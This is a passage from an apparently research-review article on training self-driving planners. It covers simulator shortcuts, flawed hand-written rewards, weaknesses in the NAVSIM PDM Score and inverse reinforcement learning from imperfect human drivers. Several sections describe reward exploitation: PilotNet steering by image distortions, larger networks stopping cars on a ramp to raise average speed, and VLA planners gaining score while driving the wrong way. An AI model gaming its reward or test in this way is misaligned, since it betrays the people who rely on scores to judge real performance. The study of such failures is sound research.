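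Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. Bansal and colleagues kept them because the recordings contained no crashes. They also added penalties to the imitation loss, including one that grows with the overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users. The network could then learn that a collision is worse than an equally large deviation into empty space. They report that the final planner drove a real car and handled turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

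The random shifts in DriveIRL's training served the same purpose. Such shifts are easy to make when the input is a list of objects or, as in ChauffeurNet, a drawing of the scene from above, because a program can move the car to a different position. They are harder to make for a planner that works from camera images, because it needs an image of the scene from a position where the camera never was.

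### Steering by distortions in the image

PilotNet is a research system in which a single neural network turns camera images into a path along the lane. To teach it to recover from drift, Bojarski and colleagues warped real images so that the car appeared to be off to one side or pointing the wrong way. They paired each warped image with a path that led back to the correct one, which was initially the path the human had driven.

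The warping program modeled the world as flat. It left everything above the horizon in place and shifted each row of pixels below the horizon sideways, with larger shifts nearer the bottom of the image. This works for a bare road, where nearby ground appears to move more than distant ground when the camera moves, but it distorts anything that stands up from the road.

If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the program shifts the view half a metre to the right, the part of a lamp post below camera height leans by about 18 degrees in the warped image, while the part above stays where it was. In a real photograph from the new position, the whole post would still be upright. Every upright object leans by the same angle, and the angle grows with the shift, so it gives the car's exact distance from the human's path. A network can return to that path by steering until the posts are straight,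 without locating the lane.

NVIDIA's test simulator, the Augmented Resimulator, contained the same clue. It let the network drive through recorded video by warping the nearest recorded frame to match the simulated car's position. A network that steered to straighten the posts followed the human driver closely and got a high score. A real camera doesn't distort the posts, so they stay upright even when the car drifts half a metre, and nothing prompts the network to steer back.

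Until 2019, simulator scores tracked performance on the road. In the middle of that year, the average simulated distance between failures kept increasing while the real car became less stable. Clips of human drivers changing lanes then got into the simulator tests by accident and exposed the cause. Networks trained only to stay in lane performed these lane changes perfectly, which they could do only if they were getting the human's path from something other than the road.

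The developers had contributed to the problem by adjusting the network, its training data and the sampling, and keeping whatever raised the simulator score. Bojarski and colleagues call this "human-engineered gradient descent". Each network was trained only to imitate, but by selecting for score, the developers favoured the networks that relied most on the distortions.

They then designed a test for the fault. A person drove the same New Jersey motorway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that steers by the road should return to the same position in both recordings, while one that steers by distortions should follow the human to each side. If the human was one metre to the left and then one metre to the right, a network that was half a metre to the same side each time scores 50%. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%.

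NVIDIA's main solution was to train the planner towards the hand-labelled centre of the lane instead of the human's path. The distortion still gave the distance to the human's path, but that path wandered around the centre by about 20 centimetres, so steering by the distortion now led to errors of roughly that size, while the lane markings gave the right answer every time. Scores on the test fell below 5%. NVIDIA also recorded with several cameras at different positions on the car and picked one at random for each training example, so the same apparent position could come with different amounts of distortion.

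Bojarski and colleagues describe the retrained networks' road performance as excellent but give no road figures from before and after the change. The best version of PilotNet averaged about 500 kilometres of motorway between takeovers, compared with about 10 for early versions, but it also benefited from much more data and many other improvements. The solution requires a correct answer that people can mark on a recording, which exists for lane keeping but not for deciding when to merge.

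### Simulators built from recordings

The company comma.ai ran into the same shortcut with a more accurate way of making images. In *reprojective simulation*, a program estimates the distance to each part of an image, places it in three dimensions and redraws the scene from a new position. This avoids the flat-world assumption, but *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) lists several remaining errors. Distance estimates are noisy, the program has to invent whatever was hidden from the original camera, and reflections and headlights look wrong at night. As in log replay, other cars don't react. The errors get worse further from the recorded position, so comma.ai usually kept the simulated car within four metres of it. This limit is particularly restrictive for practising changes of speed.

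Because the errors grow with distance, they again reveal how far the car is from the human's path. Goff and colleagues found that the driving policy exploited this. They responded by adding random noise to the output of the image-processing network, which limited the output to about 700 bits of information. This reduces its capacity to carry faint traces of the redrawing, though they don't report measuring this effect separately.

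Their alternative is a learned world model, a neural network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. The main version has 500 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 one-minute driving clips. The model also receives one second of the recording from later in the same drive, which gives it a point to aim for. If the policy drifts to the left, the model generates what the camera would see from there and predicts a path back to where the human ended up. That path becomes the training target, so the policy practises recovering from its own errors, including ones no human demonstrated.

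The generated images are not fully accurate either. When Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the model produced a somewhat smaller one.

They compared three ways of training the same policy and tested the results in a separate simulator, MetaDrive.

| Training | Settled into a good lane position | Completed lane change | Error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
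| Practice in reprojective simulation | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Practice in the world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that matched the recordings best drove the worst by far. The world model gave no advantage over reprojection in these tests. Goff and colleagues still prefer the world model because they expect it to improve with more data and computing power, whereas some of reprojection's limits are built into the method.

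Comma.ai deployed both practised policies in openpilot, its driver-assistance software, and collected data from 500 users over about two months. The policy trained by reprojection was engaged for 48.1% of the distance over 47,047 trips, and the one trained in the world model for 52.5% over 40,026 trips. These figures show that people were willing to use both systems, but they don't measure safety, since drivers supervise openpilot and can turn it off for many reasons. The policies controlled only the steering, while conventional cruise control kept the distance to the car ahead, so the trial didn't test whether this training prevents the failures to start and stop that copying the past can cause.

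Popov and colleagues trained a policy to control speed as well as steering by having it practise in a world model. The world model predicts a compressed description of the next scene instead of an image. Training penalises the policy when its actions lead to a description unlike those from the expert's driving, so it learns to steer back towards familiar situations. In one simulated town, the policy completed 80% of routes without a crash, against 30% for a similar network trained by behaviour cloning. When the researchers briefly forced the steering 30 degrees to one side, the cloned policy recovered once and then hit a guardrail, while the policy trained in the world model finished the route.

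## Training planners against hand-written driving scores

Practice in a simulator teaches a planner to recover from its mistakes, but the target is still the human's path. To teach the planner that some departures from that path are much worse than others, developers often follow imitation learning with reinforcement learning, using a hand-written driving score as the reward. This avoids the uncertainty of inferring a reward from recordings, but the engineers have to choose the score's rules and weights themselves, and the planner then optimises the score, including any mistakes in it.

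### Rewards that favour a crash over staying parked

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, rather than only its results. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded staying near the centre of the track, and its developers acknowledged that this kept their simulated racing cars from taking the best line.

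Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough detail to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. This mistake is easy to make. If a reward gives 10 points for a full trip, in proportion to distance, and deducts 3 for a collision, crashing halfway earns 2 points and staying parked earns none.

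A reward that ranks these outcomes correctly may still tolerate far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point, which is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose a successful one-kilometre trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −90. Nine successful trips then offset one crash, and those ten trips cover 9.5 km. A policy that crashes less than once every 9.5 km therefore scores better on average than staying parked. To raise that threshold to 100,000 km, a crash would have to score about −1,000,000.

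Knox and colleagues used accident statistics to roughly estimate the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. All nine reward functions allow a higher crash rate, and even the strictest allows one 2,000 times as high. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a policy crashes often early in training, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty as the policy improves. Planners first trained by imitation can already drive, so this reason applies less to them.

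The audit covered research that predates today's driving benchmarks, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes similar faults. Many of the rewards it covers deduct the same amount for every collision, whether the car nudges a bumper or hits a pedestrian at speed. One alternative multiplies the penalty by 0.5 plus the square of the speed, which makes it about 50 times as large at 15 metres per second as at 2. Nine of the reviewed publications left out comfort. The review also repeats a warning from Knox and colleagues about penalties for delay. If a reward deducts 1 point per second of waiting and 50 for a collision that ends the trip, a car stuck behind an obstacle for more than 50 seconds would have scored higher by hitting it.

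### A loophole that larger networks found

Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving policies, such as a car circling forever to collect rewards for progress. They suggest that designers had already removed such loopholes. All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably, and they would have noticed a car going in circles. But trial and error only removes the loopholes that a policy finds while designers are still adjusting the reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that the final policy then usually trains for longer, which gives it more opportunity to find others.

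A larger network may also find a loophole that a smaller one misses. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a motorway with an on-ramp, where a policy controlled some cars and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. They wanted short journeys on average but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks merged the controlled cars into the traffic. Larger ones learned to stop them on the ramp, which kept other cars from merging and let the motorway traffic flow freely. This raised the average speed but also made the average journey longer.

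Average speed can be higher when one car is stopped than when every car keeps moving, because a stopped car lowers the average by only a limited amount. If nine cars travel at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average is 27. If all ten share the road and slow to 20, the average is 20, but every car arrives. Smaller networks behaved well when trained on the same flawed reward, so good behaviour was no evidence that the reward was safe to optimise.

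### The PDM Score

Much recent work trains on the PDM Score (PDMS) from the NAVSIM benchmark. The letters stand for Predictive Driver Model. The planner proposes one four-second trajectory, and a simulated controller follows it under log replay. As *S2Planner* (2026) points out, the benchmark doesn't consult the planner again during those four seconds, so the score can't show how well it would correct a mistake. The formula is

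PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

An extended version, EPDMS, adds several tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives its weights, which make the formula

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

| Term | What it measures | Role in PDMS | Role in EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision (0.5 for hitting a static object, 0 for other at-fault collisions) | Multiplier | Multiplier |
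| DAC | Whether the car stays on the drivable area | Multiplier | Multiplier |
| DDC | Whether it drives in the correct direction | None | Multiplier |
| TLC | Whether it obeys traffic lights | None | Multiplier |
| EP | Progress along the route, as a share of an estimated safe maximum | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| TTC | Whether the time to collision stays above a limit | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| C | Whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits | Weight 2 | None |
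| LK | Lane keeping | None | Weight 2 |
| HC | Comfort, taking the car's recent motion into account | None | Weight 2 |
| EC | Consistency between successive plans | None | Weight 2 |

EPDMS also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke it too. An error in an early version of its code lowered scores, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CLOVER* (2026), for example, reports an EPDMS of 87.2 for one planner with the original code and 90.4 with the corrected code.

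The weights determine how a planner should trade one goal against another. Failing the comfort test lowers PDMS by 2/12, or about 0.17, the same as a 0.4 drop in the progress score. If two trajectories pass every other test, a smooth one that makes half the possible progress scores 0.79 and a rough one that makes full progress scores 0.83, so a planner optimising PDMS would choose the rough one.

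PDMS passes the first of Knox and colleagues' tests because a collision with another vehicle scores 0, while a car that stays still and passes the other checks scores 7/12, or 0.58. But a planner that crashed in 42% of scenes and scored a perfect 1 in the rest would do as well as one that never moved. Raising progress from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts an otherwise perfect score from 0.917 to 0.958, which is enough to offset a crash in about 4% of the four-second scenes. A planner with exact information wouldn't need to risk crashes to make more progress, but one that works from camera images can't always tell which scenes would end in a crash.

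Progress (EP) is the only term in PDMS that isn't pass or fail, apart from the half mark for collisions with static objects. A trajectory that passes every test scores (5·EP + 7)/12, so progress alone determines how these trajectories rank.

In the earlier example of approaching a slower car, PDMS would favour tailgating because it has no term for following distance. If PDMS applied to the full eight seconds, 160 metres counted as full progress, and both options passed the comfort test, keeping the long gap would cover 132.5 metres and score 0.93, while closing up to a one-second gap would cover 155 metres and score 0.99. The time-to-collision test wouldn't prevent this, because the car slows to match the one ahead, and two cars at the same speed are not on course to collide.

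### What training on the score changes

Three research groups report results before and after training on PDMS. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trains a planner to choose among 8,192 trajectories typical of human driving. The training target favours trajectories with a high PDMS and, with a smaller weight, those close to the human's. *DriveDPO* then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the planner to prefer one trajectory over another. The preferred trajectory best combines a high PDMS with similarity to the human's. The rejected trajectory is the closest to the human's among those scoring below 0.3, so the planner learns to avoid driving that looks human but fails.

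The other two groups use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The planner generates several trajectories for the same scene, the program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. *DriveFine* (Dang, Ang and colleagues, 2026) and *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) both apply GRPO to vision-language models that have already learned to imitate human driving. The table gives scores out of 100.

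| Planner and training | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO, similarity to the human only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| DriveDPO, PDMS only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| DriveDPO, both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| DriveDPO, both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |
| DriveFine, imitation | 98.0 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| DriveFine, then GRPO on PDMS | 98.3 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
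| ExploreVLA, imitation | 98.74 | 96.25 | 95.67 | 82.27 | 88.50 |
| ExploreVLA, then GRPO on PDMS | 98.82 | 97.78 | 96.50 | 83.44 | 90.19 |

You can't tell exactly where a gain came from by looking at the average of each term. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) explains that the benchmark multiplies the terms for each scene before averaging across scenes. If a planner crashes in one scene and leaves the road in another, both scenes score zero. If it does both in the same scene, the other scene can still score 1. The average collision (NC) and drivable-area (DAC) scores are the same in both cases.

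Even so, much of the improvement appears to be real. ExploreVLA left the road in 3.75% of test scenes before this training and 2.22% afterwards, which is better driving however the score is weighted. If the corrected scenes then scored about 0.92 each, they would account for roughly 1.4 of the 1.7 points gained. DriveFine's planner also left the road less often, but about half of its gain seems to come from the score's progress term.

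The version of DriveDPO trained only on PDMS made the most progress but had the worst collision and time-to-collision scores. Shang and colleagues say that ignoring what humans do made it aggressive. It doesn't seem to have exploited a loophole in PDMS, because it also had a lower PDMS than the version trained on both PDMS and human driving. More likely, the trajectories with the highest PDMS pass the safety tests narrowly, so a planner that aims for them fails whenever it slightly misjudges the scene. Staying close to human driving would then add a safety margin that PDMS doesn't reward.

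In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with a different kind of planner, one that generates trajectories to match a requested score. In the basic version, requesting a higher score eventually lowered the score the trajectories received. They attribute this to high-scoring trajectories lying at the edge of what the safety tests allow. As part of their solution, they gave the planner more detail during training, including the time to collision at each moment instead of a single pass or fail. The time-to-collision score rose from 88.8 to 94.9, and PDMS from 86.7 to 89.4.

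Most trajectories these planners generate already score well on the measure used to train them. Sheng and colleagues found that about 99% of ExploreVLA's sampled trajectories scored above 0.6 before reinforcement learning began. The planner still left the road in 3.75% of test scenes, and those trajectories would score zero, so the 99% presumably refers to training scenes. If so, reinforcement learning had few failures to learn from, and in most scenes it could only compare trajectories that differed slightly, mainly in progress.

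ExploreVLA's version of GRPO can magnify small score differences, because it calculates each trajectory's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of two trajectories scores 0.94 and the other 0.95, their advantages are −1 and 1. If the first one crashes and scores 0, the advantages are still −1 and 1. A tiny gain in progress can therefore affect training as strongly as avoiding a crash. DriveFine leaves out the division, so small differences have less influence.

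To encourage unfamiliar but safe driving, Sheng and colleagues also added a bonus for trajectories whose consequences the network predicted poorly, provided that PDMS was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, the bonus raised PDMS from 90.19 to 90.36, and lower thresholds helped even less. The researchers caution that training on fixed recordings gives a planner little practice at recovering from its own errors.

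### Faults that the score doesn't register

Zhu, Qu and colleagues at the University of North Texas and Toyota directly tested whether planners get worse in ways that PDMS doesn't measure (*When the Score Becomes the Target*, 2026). They first made 42 pairs of trajectories with nearly identical progress and the same results on the other PDMS tests. One trajectory in each pair followed the correct lane, while the other travelled an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way. The average difference in PDMS was 0.00002.

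They then compared published planners before and after training on a driving score. The first four measures in the table are out of 100. Heading jitter, in radians, measures how unevenly the planned direction changes from one point to the next.

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
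| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

DiffusionDrive and ReCogDrive fit the definition of reward exploitation best. Their scores rose while they drove the wrong way more often, kept to their lanes less well and planned more jagged paths. The DiffusionDrive comparison uses two released versions, so other changes may have contributed. Qwen-Drive, whose reward also encourages it to stay near the human's path, changed much less. The planner in *NoRD* (2026) also trains on PDMS, yet most of its unrewarded measures improved. Zhu and colleagues note that it started from a much lower score and so had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of human-derived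 motions, which may have kept its paths smooth.

Driving direction also got worse when Xu and colleagues' search picked the trajectory with the highest predicted PDMS. The network's weights didn't change, so searching harder was enough to expose the missing term. The version of the search that stays close to the original plan did better.

Studies disagree on whether training on PDMS lowers EPDMS. Dang and colleagues report that it did so substantially for two planners that generate trajectories by diffusion (gradually turning random noise into a path), and they call this reward hacking. DriveFine's own EPDMS rose by 2.3 points. Zhu and colleagues instead found that ReCogDrive's EPDMS rose and DiffusionDrive's barely changed. Different versions of the scoring code or the planners could explain the conflict. In either case, EPDMS is an incomplete check, because ReCogDrive's total rose by two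 points while its lane-keeping score, which is part of that total, fell by almost six.

NAVSIM's comfort test misses most of the jaggedness because it is lenient and measures the motion after the simulated controller has smoothed out much of the roughness. Only 0.14% of the trajectories that Zhu and colleagues evaluated failed it. Qwen-Drive's planned acceleration peaked at 1.65 m/s² on average, but the simulated car's peaked at only 0.28 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's trajectories to remove 70–74% of the jitter, the average PDMS changed by less than one point out of 100. They also replaced the pass-or-fail comfort test with three graded ones, but the newer DiffusionDrive still scored higher than the old one because the graded tests also measured the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

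### Whether the gains carry over

A planner that improves on PDMS may still drive worse in closed-loop tests, where its actions affect the situations it faces next. The evidence from these tests is mixed. In the *DriveReward* comparison described earlier, the policies trained by reinforcement learning drove better than the one trained only by imitation, but less comfortably. Shang and colleagues report that DriveDPO had the highest Bench2Drive driving score in their comparison, 62.0, but a comfort score of only 26.8, against 43.6 and 46.0 for two planners trained by imitation. They don't report a closed-loop result from before the DPO stage, so it's unclear whether that stage helped.

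Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on nuPlan with Plan-R1, a planner that learns by imitation and then trains on a modified version of nuPlan's score. Reinforcement learning raised its closed-loop score by 3.4 points out of 100 under log replay and by 6.7 when other vehicles reacted to the car. The car also stayed on the road more often. Its peak jerk increased, but the comfort pass rate hardly changed.

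Zhu and colleagues also tested planners in a simulator that produces new camera images as the car moves and lets the planner replan every half second. In one version, the car moved exactly along the planned path, and in the other, a simulated controller followed the path as closely as it could. They report that a change that improves results in one version can worsen them in the other. A higher PDMS is therefore weak evidence that a planner will drive better in a car whose controller differs from NAVSIM's.

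### Simple rewards at a large scale

Other researchers have trained good driving policies on hand-written rewards, which suggests that the method can work under the right conditions. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue that adding up many terms makes a reward harder to optimise, so they reward the policy mainly for how much of the route it completes. Serious violations end the drive, and lesser ones reduce the reward by a percentage. Processing more examples at once improved results with this simple reward but made training fail with a popular reward made of many terms. After 300 million training steps in the CARLA simulator, the policy scored 64 on a demanding set of long routes, far above earlier reinforcement-learning methods with more complicated rewards. A similar policy trained for nuPlan scored 91.3 under log replay and 90.6 when other vehicles reacted.

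In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at a much larger scale and without any recordings of human driving. Copies of the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres among one another in Gigaflow, a fast simulator developed at Apple. The policy outperformed earlier planners on three benchmarks, and in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

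These results don't show that the rewards rank every outcome correctly. If ending the drive is the only penalty for a crash, a car that crashes halfway keeps its reward for half the route, while a parked car gets nothing. Such a reward would fail Knox and colleagues' first test. This flaw has little effect on a policy that can usually finish the route safely, because finishing earns more than crashing or parking, but it matters when the car must choose between waiting and taking a risk.

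Closed-loop training may also close some loopholes in PDMS. In NAVSIM, a plan can drift into the wrong lane and still get full marks because it ends after four seconds. A policy that does this in a longer simulation soon meets oncoming traffic and loses the reward for the rest of the route. However, CaRL and Gigaflow gave their policies exact information about the road and other vehicles, while most NAVSIM planners have to work from camera images.

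*TerraTransfer++* (2026) describes an attempt to bridge that gap. A teacher policy learns to drive by self-play, and a student that sees only sensor data learns from the teacher, without human trajectories. The student scored 95.5 on the standard NAVSIM test, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8. On the harder test, which uses EPDMS and includes synthetic scenes, it scored 59.4, the highest of any sensor-based planner. A different way of choosing among the teacher's trajectories raised the teacher's score on the harder test from 62.1 to 65.6, but left its PDMS on the standard test at 95.9.

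## Inconsistent and unsafe driving in the demonstrations

Recordings of human driving can supply some of what a hand-written score leaves out. DriveDPO, for example, had fewer collisions when its training also rewarded similarity to the human driver. But people speed, follow too closely and roll through stop signs, and two careful drivers may make different choices at the same junction. Anyone who trains a planner on these recordings has to decide which of these behaviors it should learn.

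### What driving datasets contain

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measures how well drivers keep a safe distance, using 14.3 million data points. The overall score was 0.867, where 1 means full compliance. Over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, but about one in five scored below 0.75. Some of the apparent violations are recording errors, because the researchers did not correct faults specific to each dataset.

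The violation rate also depends on how researchers define a safe distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applies formal rules to German and Chinese recordings. The German drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time, and in both countries about a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the car behind. These figures assume that a driver takes one second to react, and an earlier study that left out reaction time found far fewer violations. When two cars travel at 20 metres per second and brake equally hard, the one behind needs almost no gap if its driver reacts instantly, but 20 metres if the driver takes a second.

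Some of the recorded driving is clearly dangerous. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) describes a vehicle in the AD4CHE traffic dataset travelling 8.12 metres behind the car ahead at 70.24 km/h, a gap of about 0.4 seconds.

*SinD 2.0* (2026) covers drone footage of junctions with traffic lights in several cities. A program flags vehicles that cross the stop line on red or yellow, cross a solid line just before the stop line, or appear to drive the wrong way. The rate of these violations varies greatly by location, so planners trained in different cities could learn different driving behavior.

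The driving in planners' training datasets looks cautious on average. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) gives a speed of 7.38 metres per second and a gap of 20.53 metres for nuPlan's training data, apparently as averages, which works out to a gap of about 2.8 seconds. Some drivers could still be following too closely, since the average would be about the same if nine in ten left 3 seconds and the tenth left 0.8. NAVSIM's designers evidently expected violations in the recordings, since EPDMS waives the penalty for any rule the human driver also broke.

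### Following an automated car

Drivers' habits may also change as automated cars become common. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He used Waymo's public recordings to compare 264 cases of a person following an automated car with 1,376 cases of a person following a human-driven one. They sorted most drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups, then learned a reward for each group with IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns the long-term value of each action and works out the reward from it.

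At 12 to 16 metres per second, the learned reward for non-aggressive drivers was highest at gaps of 22–28 metres (roughly 1.8 seconds) behind an automated car and 14–20 metres (roughly 1.2 seconds) behind a human-driven one. Aggressive drivers also preferred longer gaps behind automated cars. If people do change their driving around automated cars, a reward learned from today's traffic will fit their driving less well once those cars are common.

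The recorded gaps are weaker evidence of a change. The combined averages in the table's last row are calculated from the group figures Wen and colleagues report.

| Drivers | Average time gap behind automated cars | Average time gap behind human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive | 2.75 s (89 drivers) | 2.69 s (892 drivers) |
| Aggressive | 2.24 s (112 drivers) | 1.98 s (358 drivers) |
| Both groups combined | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

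Aggressive and non-aggressive drivers both left more time behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones, yet the overall averages behind the two types of car are almost equal. This could be because the researchers apparently sorted the drivers behind each type of car separately, classing 56% of those behind automated cars as aggressive, against 29% of those behind human-driven cars. Moving the closest followers from the non-aggressive group to the aggressive one raises the average gap in both groups, even if nobody drives differently. Some of the difference in learned preferences may therefore come from the sorting. Wen and colleagues also caution that the effect may depend on how a particular company's automated cars drive.

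### How a common habit becomes a reward

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that drivers usually choose what they prefer and that deviations from their preferences are random noise. It therefore treats a bad habit that most drivers share as a preference.

Suppose that 70% of recorded drivers roll through a stop sign and 30% stop fully. In a model with only these two options, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(r_roll − r_stop), so the reward advantage of rolling is

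r_roll − r_stop = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The model treats the full stops as errors, so a planner that picks the option with the highest reward rolls every time, more often than the drivers it learned from. Tesla's driver-assistance software has performed rolling stops on public roads. If 95% of drivers rolled, rolling's reward advantage would rise to 2.94. The calculation uses only how common each choice is, so it can't show how dangerous rolling is.

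In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of likelihood-based methods in general, which tend to give frequent actions more reward even when other actions are better.

Disagreement among drivers instead weakens the learned preference. If 52% stop and 48% roll, stopping has an advantage of only 0.08, which a small saving in time could outweigh. The reward function can also become completely flat. For example, half of the drivers might leave a one-second gap and half three seconds, with nobody leaving two. If the reward depends on the gap through a single weight, that weight settles at zero, because the drivers' average gap and the average of the three options are both two seconds. The model then predicts that a third of drivers will leave two seconds, and all three gaps give the planner the same reward. With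 the square of the gap as a second feature, the model would learn that nobody chooses two seconds, but one second and three would still tie.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

A driver who rolls through a stop sign may want to save time, or may intend to stop and misjudge the stop. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors, because any behaviour fits many combinations of a reward and a way of making decisions.

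A driver who always rolls instead of stopping might prefer rolling and choose well, prefer stopping but always choose the worse option, or have no preference and act from habit. All three explanations predict identical recordings, so collecting more recordings doesn't help. This problem goes beyond the reward ambiguity described earlier, which remains even when the driver is known to choose well. If the driver's way of choosing is also unknown, the recordings don't even show whether the driver likes or dislikes rolling.

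Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. An explanation that reverses both the way the driver chooses and every one of the driver's preferences fits the same driving and is hardly more complicated.

An engineer can estimate how many drivers intend to stop by making an assumption about their mistakes. For example, if everyone who wants to roll does so, but a fraction e of those who intend to stop fail to, then the share who intend to stop is 0.3 / (1 − e), where 0.3 is the share who actually stop.

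| Assumed failure rate e | Share intending to stop | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Rolling, by 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | None |
| 0.5 | 60% | Stopping, by 0.41 |

The recordings are the same in all three rows, so evidence about e has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from interviews or measurements of where drivers were looking. Methods for learning from flawed demonstrations all rely on some assumption of this kind, although many don't state it as an error rate.

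### One reward per driving style

If drivers disagree because they have different styles, a program can learn a separate reward for each style. It estimates which style each driver has, fits a reward to each style, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. For example, it might estimate that two styles are equally common, and that drivers with the first style stop fully at 90% of stop signs while drivers with the second do so at 10%. A driver who stops fully at three out of four signs would have about a 99% chance of having the first style.

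Learning a separate reward for each driving style avoids averaging drivers who leave a one-second gap with those who leave three seconds. It assumes that each driver keeps to one style and that the engineer has chosen a sensible number of styles. It doesn't remove a bad habit that every style shares. Koev (2026) adds in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, that the method produces several rewards but gives no way to choose which one the car should use.

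Wen and colleagues tested separate rewards for aggressive and non-aggressive drivers on real driving. They predicted the gap people kept when following automated cars with a normalised error of 0.204 for non-aggressive drivers and 0.212 for aggressive ones, compared with 0.273 and 0.259 for the Intelligent Driver Model fitted to the same groups. The comparison somewhat favours their model, because they picked its final version by its test error but fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to the training data. They didn't test a single reward for both groups, so their results don't show how much using separate rewards helped. The comparison by Huang, Lv and Wu described earlier addresses that more directly and favoured separate weights, though the advantage it found is probably too large.

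### Giving some drivers more weight

Other methods try to learn more from good drivers than from bad ones. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) warn in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that a learner may copy flawed behaviour, particularly in edge cases. One response they describe is to adjust the expert's influence during training.

A simple way to account for inconsistent drivers in maximum-entropy IRL is to give each driver a consistency setting β, so that the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(β·r(τ)). A driver with a high β nearly always picks the trajectory with the highest reward, while one with a β of zero picks at random. If one driver stops at 95% of stop signs and another at 60%, the model can fit both with the same preference for stopping and a β about seven times as high for the first driver. The learned reward then depends more on the consistent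 driver.

A person could rate each demonstrator's expertise by hand, but labels of driving quality are rare. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) proposes a method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise without requiring it as an input.

The assumption that good drivers are consistent can fail. If the first driver rolled through 95% of stop signs, the simple version would rate that driver as the expert with the same confidence, and would rate the second driver, who usually stops, as close to random. Weighting by consistency helps with occasional lapses, but it can reinforce a consistent bad habit.

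### Ranking the demonstrations

A ranking shows which of two demonstrations is better, even if both are flawed. The 2019 method T-REX learns a reward function that gives higher totals to demonstrations that people ranked higher. It estimates the probability that A is better than B as exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)), where R is the total reward. If people judge the full stop better in nine comparisons out of ten, stopping gets a reward advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2, even if 70% of the recorded drivers rolled through. The learned reward can also favour driving better than any of the demonstrations, provided that the differences between good and bad examples still matter in the same way beyond them.

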